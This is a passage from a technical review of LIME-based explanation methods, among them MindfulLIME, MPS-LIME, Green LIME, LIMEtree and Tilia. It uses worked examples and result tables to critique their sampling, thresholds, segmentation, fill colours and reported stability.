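4. Continue until no sample can grow further or the search reaches a depth limit. Then fit LIME's usual linear surrogate to the kept samples.

The threshold is meant to remove unrealistic images. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar take a loss of confidence as a sign that an altered X-ray no longer resembles the training data, which would make the classifier's output unreliable.

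Suppose an X-ray has four superpixels in a row, A, B, C and D, each touching the next. The classifier gives pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) a probability of 0.90. Hiding A lowers this by 0.05, B by 0.30, C by 0.20 and D by 0.60. If several are hidden, their reductions add up, but the probability cannot fall below 0. The threshold is 0.44, the value Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar used for pleural effusion.

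| Superpixels off | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | Keep |
| B | 0.60 | Keep |
| C | 0.70 | Keep |
| D | 0.30 | Discard, and delete D from the graph |
| A, B | 0.55 | Keep |
| B, C | 0.40 | Discard |
| A, B, C | 0.35 | Discard |

The method never tries A and C together, because they don't touch, and it never tries a combination that includes D. The published pseudocode does not check for duplicates, so it reaches A and B together twice, once from A and once from B. The four different masks remaining are just enough to recover the correct coefficients for A, B and C (0.05, 0.30 and 0.20).

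D is the most important region, but it is switched on in every kept sample, so the regression cannot estimate its effect. LIME's default ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients towards 0, then sets D's coefficient to exactly 0. If hiding D had lowered the probability by only 0.45, D would have passed the test and received the largest coefficient. In this example, a region's coefficient grows with its importance up to 0.46 and then drops to 0.

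### Neighbouring groups without a threshold (MPS-LIME)

An earlier method, MPS-LIME, uses the same kind of graph but has no threshold. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation*, list each individual superpixel, every touching pair and every group of three that all touch one another, and create one perturbation from each. They use groups because neighbouring superpixels often belong to the same object.

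MPS-LIME probably hides the group of superpixels and leaves the rest of the image visible, although its notation implies the reverse. Its surrogates predict the output for the complete image almost perfectly, which would be surprising if they had been fitted to images with at most three superpixels showing. On this reading, MPS-LIME uses seven masks in our example, hiding each of the four single superpixels and the pairs AB, BC and CD. A regression on these recovers all four coefficients, including D's 0.60.

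Shi and colleagues tested MPS-LIME on six photographs with the Inception classifier. MPS-LIME had an R² between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.35 to 0.74 for LIME, and took about half as long. For the original images, its surrogate's predictions were within 0.016 of the classifier's, whereas LIME's surrogate predicted 1.63 for a chameleon to which the classifier had assigned a probability of 0.99.

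The R² comparison is weaker than it looks, because each method seems to have been scored on its own samples. A model's output is usually closer to linear when only one to three superpixels are missing than when half of them are, so MPS-LIME may have had an easier function to fit. Its accuracy at the original image is better evidence, although it comes from only six photographs. Shi and colleagues did not measure repeatability.

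### The chest X-ray experiment

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar trained a neural network on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays whose labels come from an automated reading of radiologists' reports. They tested the explanations on 200 images from VinDr-CXR, a second collection in which radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities. They explained each image ten times and compared three segmentation algorithms, three sample sizes for LIME and three depth limits for MindfulLIME. This table gives the average time per explanation in seconds, with MindfulLIME's average number of samples in brackets:

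| Segmentation (average superpixels) | LIME, 1,000 samples | LIME, 4,000 samples | MindfulLIME, 2 levels | MindfulLIME, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC (49) | 11.6 | 46.2 | 14.5 (173) | 91.7 (1,183) |
| Quickshift (66) | 12.0 | 47.7 | 21.7 (261) | 258 (3,275) |
| Felzenszwalb (158) | 13.8 | 54.9 | 69.4 (834) | 1,763 (17,836) |

The paper calls MindfulLIME efficient because it usually needs fewer samples, but it was slower than LIME's default in every configuration. With four levels and 158 superpixels, one explanation took 29 minutes. MindfulLIME took about 80 milliseconds per sample, and LIME took about 12. One likely reason is that LIME can send images to the classifier in batches, whereas MindfulLIME, according to its pseudocode, sends them one at a time. The sample counts may also exclude discarded images, which still have to be classified.

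MindfulLIME's main result is a stability of 100%. The paper defines stability as the average overlap between the explanation and the radiologists' boxes over ten runs. Under that definition, 100% would mean that every explanation matched the boxes perfectly, so the figure can only mean that the method gave identical output under identical conditions. Like DLIME's Jaccard distance of 0, this result follows from the fact that the method doesn't sample randomly.

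The method can still lack robustness. If a slight change in exposure lowers one probability from 0.441 to 0.439, and so below the threshold, a superpixel disappears from the graph along with every combination that would have included it. The thresholds come from a small random subset of CheXpert, so a hospital that recalculated them on another subset could get different explanations for the same patient.

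The comparison with the radiologists' boxes is more informative. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar convert the explanation and the boxes into probability distributions over the pixels and compute 1 minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a score of 1 means the distributions are identical. MindfulLIME scored higher than LIME in every setting, with either the top superpixel or the top four.

This score can't measure distance when an explanation and a box don't overlap, although the MindfulLIME paper uses it for that purpose. When two distributions share no pixels, their divergence is always 1, so an explanation just outside the box scores 0, the same as one in the opposite lung. The results therefore show better overlap but don't show that distances are shorter.

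A good match with the boxes also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the classifier. If the network had learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful explanation would highlight the label and score 0.

The version with two levels scored best in all but one setting, so searching deeper usually made the match worse, despite taking more computation. This suggests that MindfulLIME's advantage comes from hiding only one or two superpixels at a time. A comparison with MPS-LIME, or with MindfulLIME without its threshold, would have tested this, but the paper includes neither.

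### What the threshold removes

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) supports Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar's concern about unrealistic images. It reports that blacked-out regions can distort LIME's explanations, and that this affects an ordinary convolutional network more than a vision transformer or a network retrained on images with missing parts.

But low confidence is a poor test of realism. A healthy chest X-ray is realistic, and a good classifier gives it a low probability of pleural effusion. If hiding a superpixel removes the visible signs of disease, the probability should fall. A strange-looking image can also lower the probability, and the threshold doesn't separate the two cases, so it tends to discard the samples that would reveal the most important regions.

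Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a simple model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel and the fill is black, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. But MindfulLIME's threshold would discard every image in which the shape is hidden, so all the remaining samples would have an output of 1 and every coefficient would be 0.

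Interchangeable regions cause a similar problem. Suppose two neighbouring superpixels both show fluid, and hiding either one lowers the probability from 0.90 to only 0.88, but hiding both lowers it to 0.20. The threshold discards the image with both hidden, so each superpixel gets a coefficient of 0.02. LIME would give each 0.35 in the large-sample limit with equal weights.

How often this matters depends on the condition. The threshold for each condition is the classifier's average probability on images it labels correctly, which was 0.16 for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and 0.79 for pneumothorax (air around the lung). Few altered images are likely to fall below 0.16. But some correctly labelled images must have a probability below the average even before any region is hidden. For those images, the method keeps only the masks that raise the probability, so an explanation could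 be based on only a few samples.

A fixed order can be a disadvantage even without a threshold. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared several ways of choosing masks on 1,000 photographs and three networks. One method uses a fixed order, starting with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything and working towards the middle. They scored each explanation by hiding the least important pixels first, then the most important first, and taking the difference in the average predicted probability, so higher is better. With LIME's regression and 50 samples, the fixed order scored 13.3% and random masks 6.8%. With 400 samples, the fixed order scored 15.6% and random masks 24.1%.

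The scoring probably favours random masks, because both hide large parts of the image. The result is still a reason for caution about MindfulLIME, which tests each superpixel with almost everything else visible. A fixed order seems most useful when the query budget is very small.

### Segmentation and fill colour

MindfulLIME's explanations depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. In Garreau and Mardaoui's model, a superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1. If the boundaries split the shape across two superpixels, each gets about 0.5. If they split it across three, each gets about 0.25. This happens even if only a few pixels fall on the other side of a boundary.

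On real photographs, Pihlgren and Främling found that the segmentation mattered more than the formula that turns outputs into importance scores. Replacing a square grid with SLIC, which groups pixels by colour and position, raised the score of LIME's regression from 15.0% to 17.4%.

SLIC does much worse on scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, from September 2026, explains the predictions of a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. The study compares superpixels with boxes around each piece of text and with a plain grid. The insertion score is the model's average confidence as the regions reappear on a blank page, starting with the most important.

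| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

All four rows use ordinary LIME with random masks. With only 16 regions, which masks are drawn hardly affects the ranking, so a coarser segmentation can provide most of MindfulLIME's repeatability. But a coarse region can hide the real reason for a prediction.

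Many documents in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals their type, and networks learn to rely on it. In a sample of 60 documents, the code ranked first in 15 when the regions were text boxes. With SLIC superpixels, it was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 because the superpixels had merged the code with the background. A fixed traversal of the same superpixels would have the same problem on every run.

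The fill colour can hide an important region too. For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a superpixel's large-sample coefficient is

Σ λᵤ(ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ),

where the sum runs over its pixels, λᵤ is the model's weight for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's value and ξ̄ᵤ is the value of the fill. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of a region, with λᵤ = 1 throughout, and the region has four pixels with values 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. A black fill gives a coefficient of 3.6. The region's own average, 0.9, leaves the total brightness unchanged and gives a coefficient of 0.

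MindfulLIME uses this average fill, which seems a bad choice for X-rays. Fluid often appears as an even white area, so filling a patch of it with its average colour leaves it white. This may also be why the threshold did less damage in the experiment than in our examples, since hiding a superpixel this way may barely change the prediction.

No simple fill solves the problem in general. The July 2026 study *Inpainting Insights* tried eight deterministic fills, including black, each superpixel's average colour, the average colour of its neighbours and the median colour at the image's edge. On a photograph of a band-aid, none made the band-aid the most important superpixel. According to the study, such failures can occur because the fill resembles what it replaces or because the outline of the filled superpixel reveals what was there.

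The study's own method instead fills the gaps with LaMa, a neural network that paints in a plausible background, and did identify the band-aid. On a standard measure of how far altered images differ from real photographs, LaMa's fills scored 6.7 and average-colour fills 30.5 (lower is better). The explanations improved less, with the average score going from −1.63 to −1.82 at the best setting on a test of whether the highlighted area alone is enough for the classifier (lower is again better). An explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4, and repeated runs agreed slightly less (0.85 against 0.89).

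MindfulLIME's fixed masks would remove that disagreement if the inpainting network always filled a given gap the same way. More realistic fills would also reduce the need for a confidence threshold, so images in which the prediction drops sharply could be kept for fitting the surrogate. But LaMa was trained on photographs of places and faces, so a hospital would need a version trained on chest X-rays.

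## Perturbations chosen by optimal experimental design (Green LIME)

MindfulLIME chooses perturbations based on the layout of the image. Statisticians who plan laboratory and industrial experiments instead choose measurements based on the regression they intend to fit. For a straight line, they can work out in advance which settings will determine the slope most precisely. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) applies this field, called *design of experiments*, to LIME's explanations of tabular data. The name refers to the energy the method is intended to save by needing fewer queries.

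### D-optimal designs

Write each query as a displacement u = (u₁, …, u_d) from the target instance, and let h(u) = (1, u₁, …, u_d). The *information matrix* of a set of queries is

M = Σ h(u)·h(u)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the queries. If every output contains independent noise with variance s², the coefficients of an ordinary regression have the covariance matrix s²·M⁻¹. A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of M, which makes the joint uncertainty about the coefficients as small as possible. M depends only on where the queries are, so we can find the design without running the black-box model. MathWorks, which sells software for such designs, describes them as model-specific, because a design that is best for a straight line may be poor for a curve.

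For the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·[x₂ > 1], we use a square around the target (1, 0.9) with a half-width of 0.5. The D-optimal set of four queries for a linear surrogate is the square's four corners, with a determinant of 4. T-Explainer with a step of 0.5 would query the midpoints of the four sides, whose determinant is 1. Each corner query provides information about both slopes, while each midpoint query provides information about only one. Points drawn uniformly at random from the square are even less efficient. We would need about three times as many of them as corner points to estimate the slopes equally precisely.

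### How Green LIME uses the distance weights

Green LIME standardises the features, leaves out LIME's bins, and gives each query LIME's distance weight λ. It then searches for the design that minimises the determinant of

R = A⁻¹BA⁻¹, with A = Σ pλ·h(u)h(u)ᵀ and B = Σ pλ²·h(u)h(u)ᵀ,

where p is the share of the queries at each point. Apart from a constant factor, R is the covariance matrix of the coefficients in a weighted regression. With equal weights it reduces to M⁻¹, so the search becomes an ordinary search for a D-optimal design.

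The corners of a square are all equally far from its centre, so they have the same distance weight λ, which cancels out of R. Moving all four corners outwards therefore always lowers the determinant, whatever the kernel width, so by this criterion alone the best square is the largest one allowed.

The search in the paper stops much earlier. In an illustration with two features and a kernel width of 0.25, it ends with four points with a weight of about 1/8. This is probably because the stopping rule only checks whether adding any single point from a grid would help. A point slightly further out has a lower weight than the existing ones, so on a coarse grid, adding it doesn't seem to help. For one feature and a grid spacing of 0.03, a pair of points first passes the check at about 0.54 from the target. With a grid ten times finer, it would first pass at just over 1. The size of the neighbourhood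 therefore depends partly on the grid spacing, which is unrelated to the model or the data.

Green LIME also isn't fully deterministic. Its design search has no random step, but a design for two features has only about four points, and the user may want more queries. Repeating a measurement in a physical experiment averages out noise, but a black-box model normally returns the same output for the same input. Green LIME therefore *jitters* the design points, that is, it adds a little random noise to copies of them. In the illustration, the 500 queries are the four design points, the target instance and 495 jittered copies, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

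Stadler and colleagues expect the outputs of complex models to vary erratically between nearby points, so that the average over a small cluster is more representative than a single output. That may be true of some models, but the clusters cover very little of the neighbourhood. If we jitter the corners in our example by 0.01, the outputs change by a few hundredths, and almost all of the 495 queries give the same information as the first four. Without the jitter, the method would be deterministic and need five queries.

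### A perfect fit with the wrong value

At the four corners of our square, f has these values:

| | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1.4 | 3.25 | 5.25 |
| x₂ = 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A linear regression on the four corners gives a slope of 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. It reproduces all four outputs exactly, so its R² is 1. But at the centre, where f is 1, it predicts 2.75, the average of the four outputs.

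We can add the centre and the midpoints of the sides to make a grid of nine points, with three levels of each feature. The slopes are still 2 and 3, but the R² falls to 0.81 and the fitted value at the centre falls to 2.17. The next table also gives each surrogate's R² over the whole square, weighted uniformly.

| Design | Queries | Value at the target (true value 1) | R² on the design points | R² over the square |
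|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 4 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Corners and centre | 5 | 2.40 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Nine-point grid | 9 | 2.17 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The design with the best score on its own points performs worst over the whole square. LIME's R² has the same weakness, though less severe, because thousands of scattered points leave fewer regions where an error can go undetected. Measuring fidelity reliably with a small design requires separate test points. Stadler and colleagues use 1,001 evenly spaced test points to measure the error in their experiment.

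All three designs give the same slope for x₂, and would do so for a step anywhere between 0.9 and 1.4. The best straight line over the whole square has a slope of 4.32, because the step is near the middle, where it affects the trend most. So even the nine-point grid gives a slope about 30% too low.

Green LIME always includes the target instance in the regression. Stadler and colleagues argue that this pulls the explanation towards the target if the neighbourhood is too wide. With a weight of 1/8 on the corners and 1 on the centre, including the target lowers the fitted value at the centre from 2.75 to 1.58. But users read the slopes, which do not change because the centre of a symmetric design has no influence on them. The effect on the fitted value also shrinks as jittered copies are added, and with 499 points at or around the corners the value returns to 2.72.

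### Ten queries on a polynomial

In the February 2025 version of the paper, Stadler and colleagues test Green LIME on a single curve, a one-feature polynomial of degree five from *OptiLIME*. They explain 11 evenly spaced points between 0 and 10, with 100 runs per point, and give LIME and Green LIME ten queries each. The error is the squared difference between the surrogate and the polynomial, averaged with LIME's distance weights.

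They also report the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the polynomial's, averaged over the runs. With only one feature, this correlation has the same size for every sloping line, and its sign depends only on whether the line rises or falls, so we can work out from the averages how often LIME's line sloped the wrong way. The rows below run from the narrowest kernel to the widest.

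| Target | Kernel width | LIME's error | Green LIME's error | LIME runs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 34,171 | 34,165 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 16,720 | 16,616 | 7 |
| 0 | 0.060 | 16,482 | 16,303 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 66,322 | 63,787 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.073 | 48,246 | 37,971 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.108 | 16,466 | 16,312 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 180,577 | 244,295 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.178 | 26,762 | 24,335 | 0 |
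| 6 | 0.181 | 24,685 | 21,200 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.249 | 30,341 | 25,904 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.285 | 19,112 | 18,564 | 0 |

Green LIME's line had the right sign in every run, which is the paper's best result, although Stadler and colleagues don't emphasize it. LIME's mistakes all occurred at narrow kernel widths. LIME spreads its points as widely as the training data, so at a width of 0.06 only about one random draw in ten lands within two kernel widths of the target. With nine random draws, LIME often has no useful point besides the target, whereas Green LIME places its points close enough to the target to be useful. Stadler and colleagues plot the slopes from all the runs and find that Green LIME's vary less, because the design points anchor the sample.

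The errors are less convincing. Green LIME's error is lower for ten of the 11 targets, but for half of those the difference is under 3%. For the target at 10, Green LIME's error is 35% higher, which the paper attributes to a boundary effect, and this one case makes its average over all 11 targets 8% higher than LIME's. The reported errors also probably include something besides the local misfit. The squared error of a good straight-line fit to a smooth curve shrinks with roughly the fourth power of the neighbourhood's width, so it should be close to zero at a width of 0.01, but the reported error is higher there than at 0.285.

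### The argument about cost

Stadler and colleagues write in their abstract that Green LIME reduces LIME's computational effort "by a significant amount". Their experiment does not measure that reduction, because both methods had ten queries. To measure it, they would have had to increase the number of queries LIME made until its explanations were as steady as Green LIME's.

Their reasoning is still sound. A company trains a model once but may run it millions of times, so the cost of running it can exceed the cost of training. If every prediction must come with a LIME explanation, the default of 5,000 queries multiplies the number of runs by about 5,000. Many of those queries have almost no weight in the regression. (Some versions of LIME reduce the waste by keeping the random draws and choosing them adaptively.)

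The experiment set its kernel widths with OptiLIME's procedure, which runs LIME repeatedly at different settings. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that this would make no sense for a model that is expensive to run. A user who followed the experiment exactly would use far more queries to choose the width than the design could save.

The number of corners also doubles with every feature, reaching 268 million for 28 features. Experimenters avoid this with *fractional factorial designs*, which use a carefully chosen subset of the corners. For 28 features, 32 corners are enough to estimate every slope, while T-Explainer needs 57 queries for one step size. But in 28 dimensions, a corner is more than five times as far from the target as the centre of a face, and it differs from the target in every feature. If the features are correlated, many corners will describe customers or patients who could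 not exist.

### What a straight-line design cannot detect

D-optimality minimises the effect of noise in the outputs. As Stadler and colleagues point out, a black-box model usually has no noise, so the only error comes from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear function. Their derivation includes a term for this error but assumes it is negligible, so the design does not account for it.

Fractional designs make this worse, because an interaction between two features can look like the effect of a third. The statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a design for three features that uses four of the eight corners. With the low and high levels coded as −1 and +1, the design sets x₃ equal to x₁·x₂. Suppose the black-box model is f = x₁·x₂. The output equals x₃ at all four points, so the regression gives x₃ a slope of 1 and the other two features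 a slope of 0, with an R² of 1. Every run produces this same explanation, which attributes the output entirely to x₃ even though the model doesn't use it.

NIST recommends a *foldover*, which repeats the design with every sign reversed. Here it adds the other four corners. The regression then gives every feature a slope of 0 and has an R² of 0, so the user can at least see that a linear explanation has failed.

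Curvature is easier to check for. SAS's *Example 7.3 Factorial Design with Center Points* notes that two-level designs assume a nearly linear response, and suggests testing this with points at the centre. If the linear surrogate is right, the output at the centre should equal the average of the corners. In our example the centre gives 1 and the corners average 2.75, so the surrogate is clearly wrong. NIST advises three to five centre runs because physical measurements vary, but a deterministic model needs only one. The explainer already has that run, because the centre is the target instance and its output is the prediction being explained. Any method with a symmetric design could therefore report this gap without running the model again.

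The check can miss curvature that cancels out, as in x₁² − x₂², where the centre equals the average of the corners. It also missed the interaction in the example with three features, where both values are 0. Stat-Ease, another software company, explains that the check measures only the sum of all the squared terms, so it cannot show which feature is responsible for the curvature it finds.

Finding the responsible feature takes more levels. In our square, four more queries at the midpoints of the sides are enough. The average value at the two midpoints along x₁ is 1.25, which is 0.25 above the value at the centre. Along x₂, the average is 2.5, which is 1.5 above it. These differences add up to the whole gap of 1.75, most of which comes from x₂.

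With more features, a full three-level grid soon becomes impossible, as 28 features would need 23 trillion points. A *central composite design* combines a set of corners with two points per feature along the axes and one or more at the centre. For 28 features, the 32 corners, their foldover and 56 axis points come to 120 queries, far fewer than LIME's 5,000.

The extra levels also allow a surrogate with squared terms, but this brings back the original problem. Such a surrogate fits our nine points exactly (R² = 1), yet at (1, 1.1), just past the step, it predicts 1.84, but f is 4. A small decision tree fitted to the same points could represent the jump, but no surrogate fitted to them could locate it more precisely than between 0.9 and 1.4.

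## Decision trees as the local model (LIMEtree and Tilia)

A regression tree, unlike a straight line, can represent the jump in f at x₂ = 1. On the nine-point grid from the previous section, a tree with one split, between x₂ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1.4, explains 75% of the variance. A second level of splits, on x₁, raises this to 97%, compared with 81% for the linear surrogate.

Over the rest of the square, the trees do much worse than the line. The grid points don't determine exactly where the jump is, and tree software normally puts the split halfway between the two grid levels, at 1.15. Both trees are so wrong by about 3 when x₂ is between 1 and 1.15. If we instead fit the surrogates to very many points spread evenly over the square, the split is at 1 and the trees do better than the line. The table gives the R² in each case.

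| Surrogate | Fitted to the grid, scored on the grid | Fitted to the grid, scored over the square | Fitted to many points, scored over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Tree, one split | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Tree, two levels | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.97 |

A set of points that suits a linear surrogate may suit a tree badly, because a line can be fitted well to a few points placed far apart, while a tree needs points close to every place where the output changes.

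Papers often change both the points and the surrogate, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. For example, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents HF-LIME, which draws its points from a ball around the target instance and fits MARS, a regression made of straight segments joined at bends. The paper reports significantly lower errors than LIME's and credits the new sampling and surrogate jointly. Its comparison with LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but fits a line, gives better evidence of the surrogate's effect.

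Fixing the sample points makes an explanation repeatable, even with a linear surrogate. Replacing the linear surrogate with a tree can improve the fit, but the explanation can still change from run to run if the points are random.

### One tree for several classes (LIMEtree)

LIME fits a separate linear model for each class the user asks about. Sokol and Flach (2020) object that these explanations can be hard to combine, because each describes a single class against all the others. Their method, LIMEtree, instead fits one *multi-output* regression tree. Each leaf holds a predicted probability for every class of interest, so all the classes share the same splits.

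The method grows the tree level by level until its error falls below a threshold that the user sets. For two or more classes, the error is

(1/Σω) · Σ ω · ½ Σ_c (f_c − g_c)²,

where the outer sums run over the perturbations, ω is a perturbation's distance weight, and f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the black-box model and the tree give class c. The factor of ½ keeps the error between 0 and 1, because the inner sum can reach 2 if the model and the tree are each certain of a different class.

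Sokol and Flach also object to LIME's assumption that the effects of superpixels add up. In a photograph of a husky, LIME gave two neighbouring superpixels coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3 for the class "Eskimo dog". The classifier's probability for that class was 77% with only the first superpixel visible, and revealing the second raised it to just 81%.

A tree can represent this kind of overlap. In the example from the section on MindfulLIME, hiding either of two interchangeable superpixels lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, but hiding both lowers it to 0.20. If the four combinations of hidden and visible superpixels are weighted equally, LIME's linear model gives each superpixel a coefficient of 0.35 and predicts 1.065 for the original image, which is impossible for a probability. A tree with four leaves reproduces the probabilities for all four combinations.

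### The fidelity guarantee and its cost

The same reasoning works for any number of superpixels or words. Once we choose a fill colour, each of the 2^d patterns of d on-off features corresponds to exactly one image. A tree with d levels can split on every feature along every path, so each pattern gets its own leaf, and the leaf's value is the model's output for that image. If the model is deterministic, the tree matches it on every pattern.

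A complete tree is therefore a lookup table, and its perfect score follows from its construction, like DLIME's Jaccard distance of 0. The guarantee also covers only the images that one segmentation and one fill colour can produce. In the husky photograph, hiding everything except the most important superpixel left "Eskimo dog" at 77% when the fill was each superpixel's average colour, but at 9% when it was black. The two fills would give different complete trees, both with perfect fidelity.

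Querying every pattern removes the random draw, whether the local model is a tree or a linear model. Unlike fixing the seed, it leaves no other set of patterns that could have been chosen. The number of queries doubles with each extra feature. Ten features need 1,024 queries, about the same as LIME's default for images, but 20 need 1,048,576. At the 12 milliseconds per image that LIME took in the MindfulLIME experiment, those 1,048,576 queries would take three and a half hours.

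Sokol and Flach suggest keeping the number of features low by letting the user merge superpixels into meaningful parts, such as a dog's ears and muzzle. This makes enumeration practical, but the regions are coarser.

The same guarantee doesn't hold for numeric tabular data, because LIME gives every value in a bin the same code. Even a complete tree must then give points with identical codes the same prediction when the model's predictions for them differ.

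### Exact answers from a tree too large to read

A complete tree for ten features has 1,024 leaves, too many for a person to read. In the journal version, *LIMETREE* (2025), Sokol and Flach argue that this matters little because software can search the tree and present only short answers. A user can ask what would happen if certain superpixels were missing, or what smallest change would alter the predicted class.

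Their example is a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball divided into eight superpixels, so testing every combination of hidden superpixels takes only 256 queries. The classifier gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28% and "golden retriever" 0.67%. Hiding the ball changed the prediction to golden retriever, at 97%. But hiding one particular superpixel along with the ball changed the prediction back to tennis ball. A user could not guess this from LIME's large positive coefficient for the ball, and a random sample of combinations might miss it.

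These answers are exact mainly because of the enumeration, and a program could search the list of 256 outputs directly. The tree helps mainly when it is small enough to draw, but a small tree loses the full guarantee.

Sokol and Flach offer a compromise for smaller trees. They replace each leaf's average with the model's output for the least altered image in that leaf. This makes the leaf exact for that image but usually raises the average error. Suppose the tree for our two interchangeable superpixels has only one split, on whether the first is visible. The "hidden" leaf covers outputs of 0.88 and 0.20, which average 0.54. Replacing the average with 0.88 makes the leaf exact when only the first superpixel is missing, but raises its error from 0.34 to 0.68 when both are missing.

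### LIMEtree's tests

*LIMETREE* compares these versions with LIME on three image datasets and two tabular ones. For images, both LIME and the trees used every on-off pattern, so any difference in error comes from the surrogate. For tabular data, the experiment still drew 10,000 random points around each instance.

The table shows the weighted squared error for the top predicted class, multiplied by 100. The small trees have two-thirds of the maximum depth. The adjusted trees, which use the compromise above, have three-quarters of the maximum depth for images and the full depth for tabular data.

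| Dataset | LIME | Small tree | Adjusted tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.34 | 2.17 | 2.77 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.33 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Wine | 2.9 | 0.8 | 55.4 | 0.7 |
| Forest cover | 5.9 | 0.6 | 45.6 | 0.6 |

On ImageNet, LIME is typically off by about 19 percentage points, and the small tree by about 8. This difference is good evidence that interactions between superpixels matter in real classifiers.

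On tabular data, the adjusted tree does worse than a surrogate that always predicts 0.5, whose error could not exceed 25 on this scale. Sokol and Flach attribute this to the bins, because many different points share each leaf's least altered pattern.

They also describe the small tree as two-thirds as complex as LIME, which understates the tree's complexity. They measure a tree by its depth and a linear model by its number of coefficients. With nine superpixels, two-thirds of the maximum depth is six levels, which allows up to 64 leaves, while LIME has nine coefficients and an intercept.

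A small user study points to the same problem. Eight participants, six with a background in machine learning, looked at an image divided into three parts, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They saw six LIME explanations and one three-level tree covering the same six predictions. They then answered questions such as how the cat's presence affects the model's confidence that there is a dog.

The participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. But all eight rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. Sokol and Flach conclude that the participants were overconfident with LIME. That is plausible, though eight people are too few to settle it. It is also worrying that the participants found a tree with at most eight leaves hard to use, even though most of them knew machine learning.

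### Tilia still samples at random

*Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) keeps LIME's random perturbations and replaces only the linear model, using a regression tree instead. The tree's depth is chosen by cross-validation, between 2 and 10 levels. The explanation uses each feature's importance, measured by mean decrease in impurity, instead of coefficients. These importances are never negative, so Tilia keeps them positive for the predicted class and makes them negative for the other classes.

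Li and colleagues tested Tilia on eight tabular datasets, with random forests as the black-box models, and on 2,000 book reviews. Their baselines were LIME, S-LIME, DLIME, BayLIME (which uses a Bayesian regression) and CALIME (which generates points that respect causal relations between features). They ran each method with its own surrogate and again with a tree, which is a sensible way to separate the effect of the sampler from that of the surrogate.

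The table compares LIME with and without the tree, for the first class in each dataset. The Jaccard distance is the average over pairs of five runs.

| Dataset (features) | R²: line | R²: tree | Jaccard distance: line | Jaccard distance: tree | Seconds: line | Seconds: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Phoneme (5) | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
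| Diabetes (8) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Glass (9) | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| Ionosphere (34) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Fri_c4 (100) | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 3.25 |
| Tecator (124) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 3.89 |
| Clean1 (168) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 5.40 |

The tree fits better on every dataset, which makes sense because a random forest's output changes in steps. But the tree takes 4 to 39 times as long, mostly because of the search for the right depth.

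The abstract's claim of "entirely consistent explanations" holds only on iris and diabetes, where the distance is 0 for every class. Across all the datasets, the tree is more repeatable than the linear model for 11 classes, less repeatable for seven and equally repeatable for two. The tree is clearly less repeatable on ionosphere.

### Why random points can give the same tree

A tree first makes the split that reduces its error most. If that split scores much better than the next best one, a new random sample changes both scores slightly but not their order. Li and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the *split margin* and show that a tree keeps the same split as long as sampling noise changes the scores by less than the margin.

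In our running example, the split at x₂ = 1 explains 86% of the variance over the square, and the best split on x₁ explains 10%. A tree fitted to almost any reasonable sample would split on x₂ first, although the exact threshold would vary.

Tilia's way of comparing explanations also hides small differences. It scores each positive importance 1 if it is at or below the median of the positive importances, and 2 if it is above. On iris, which has four features, two runs therefore match whenever the same two features rank highest, even if the underlying importances differ.

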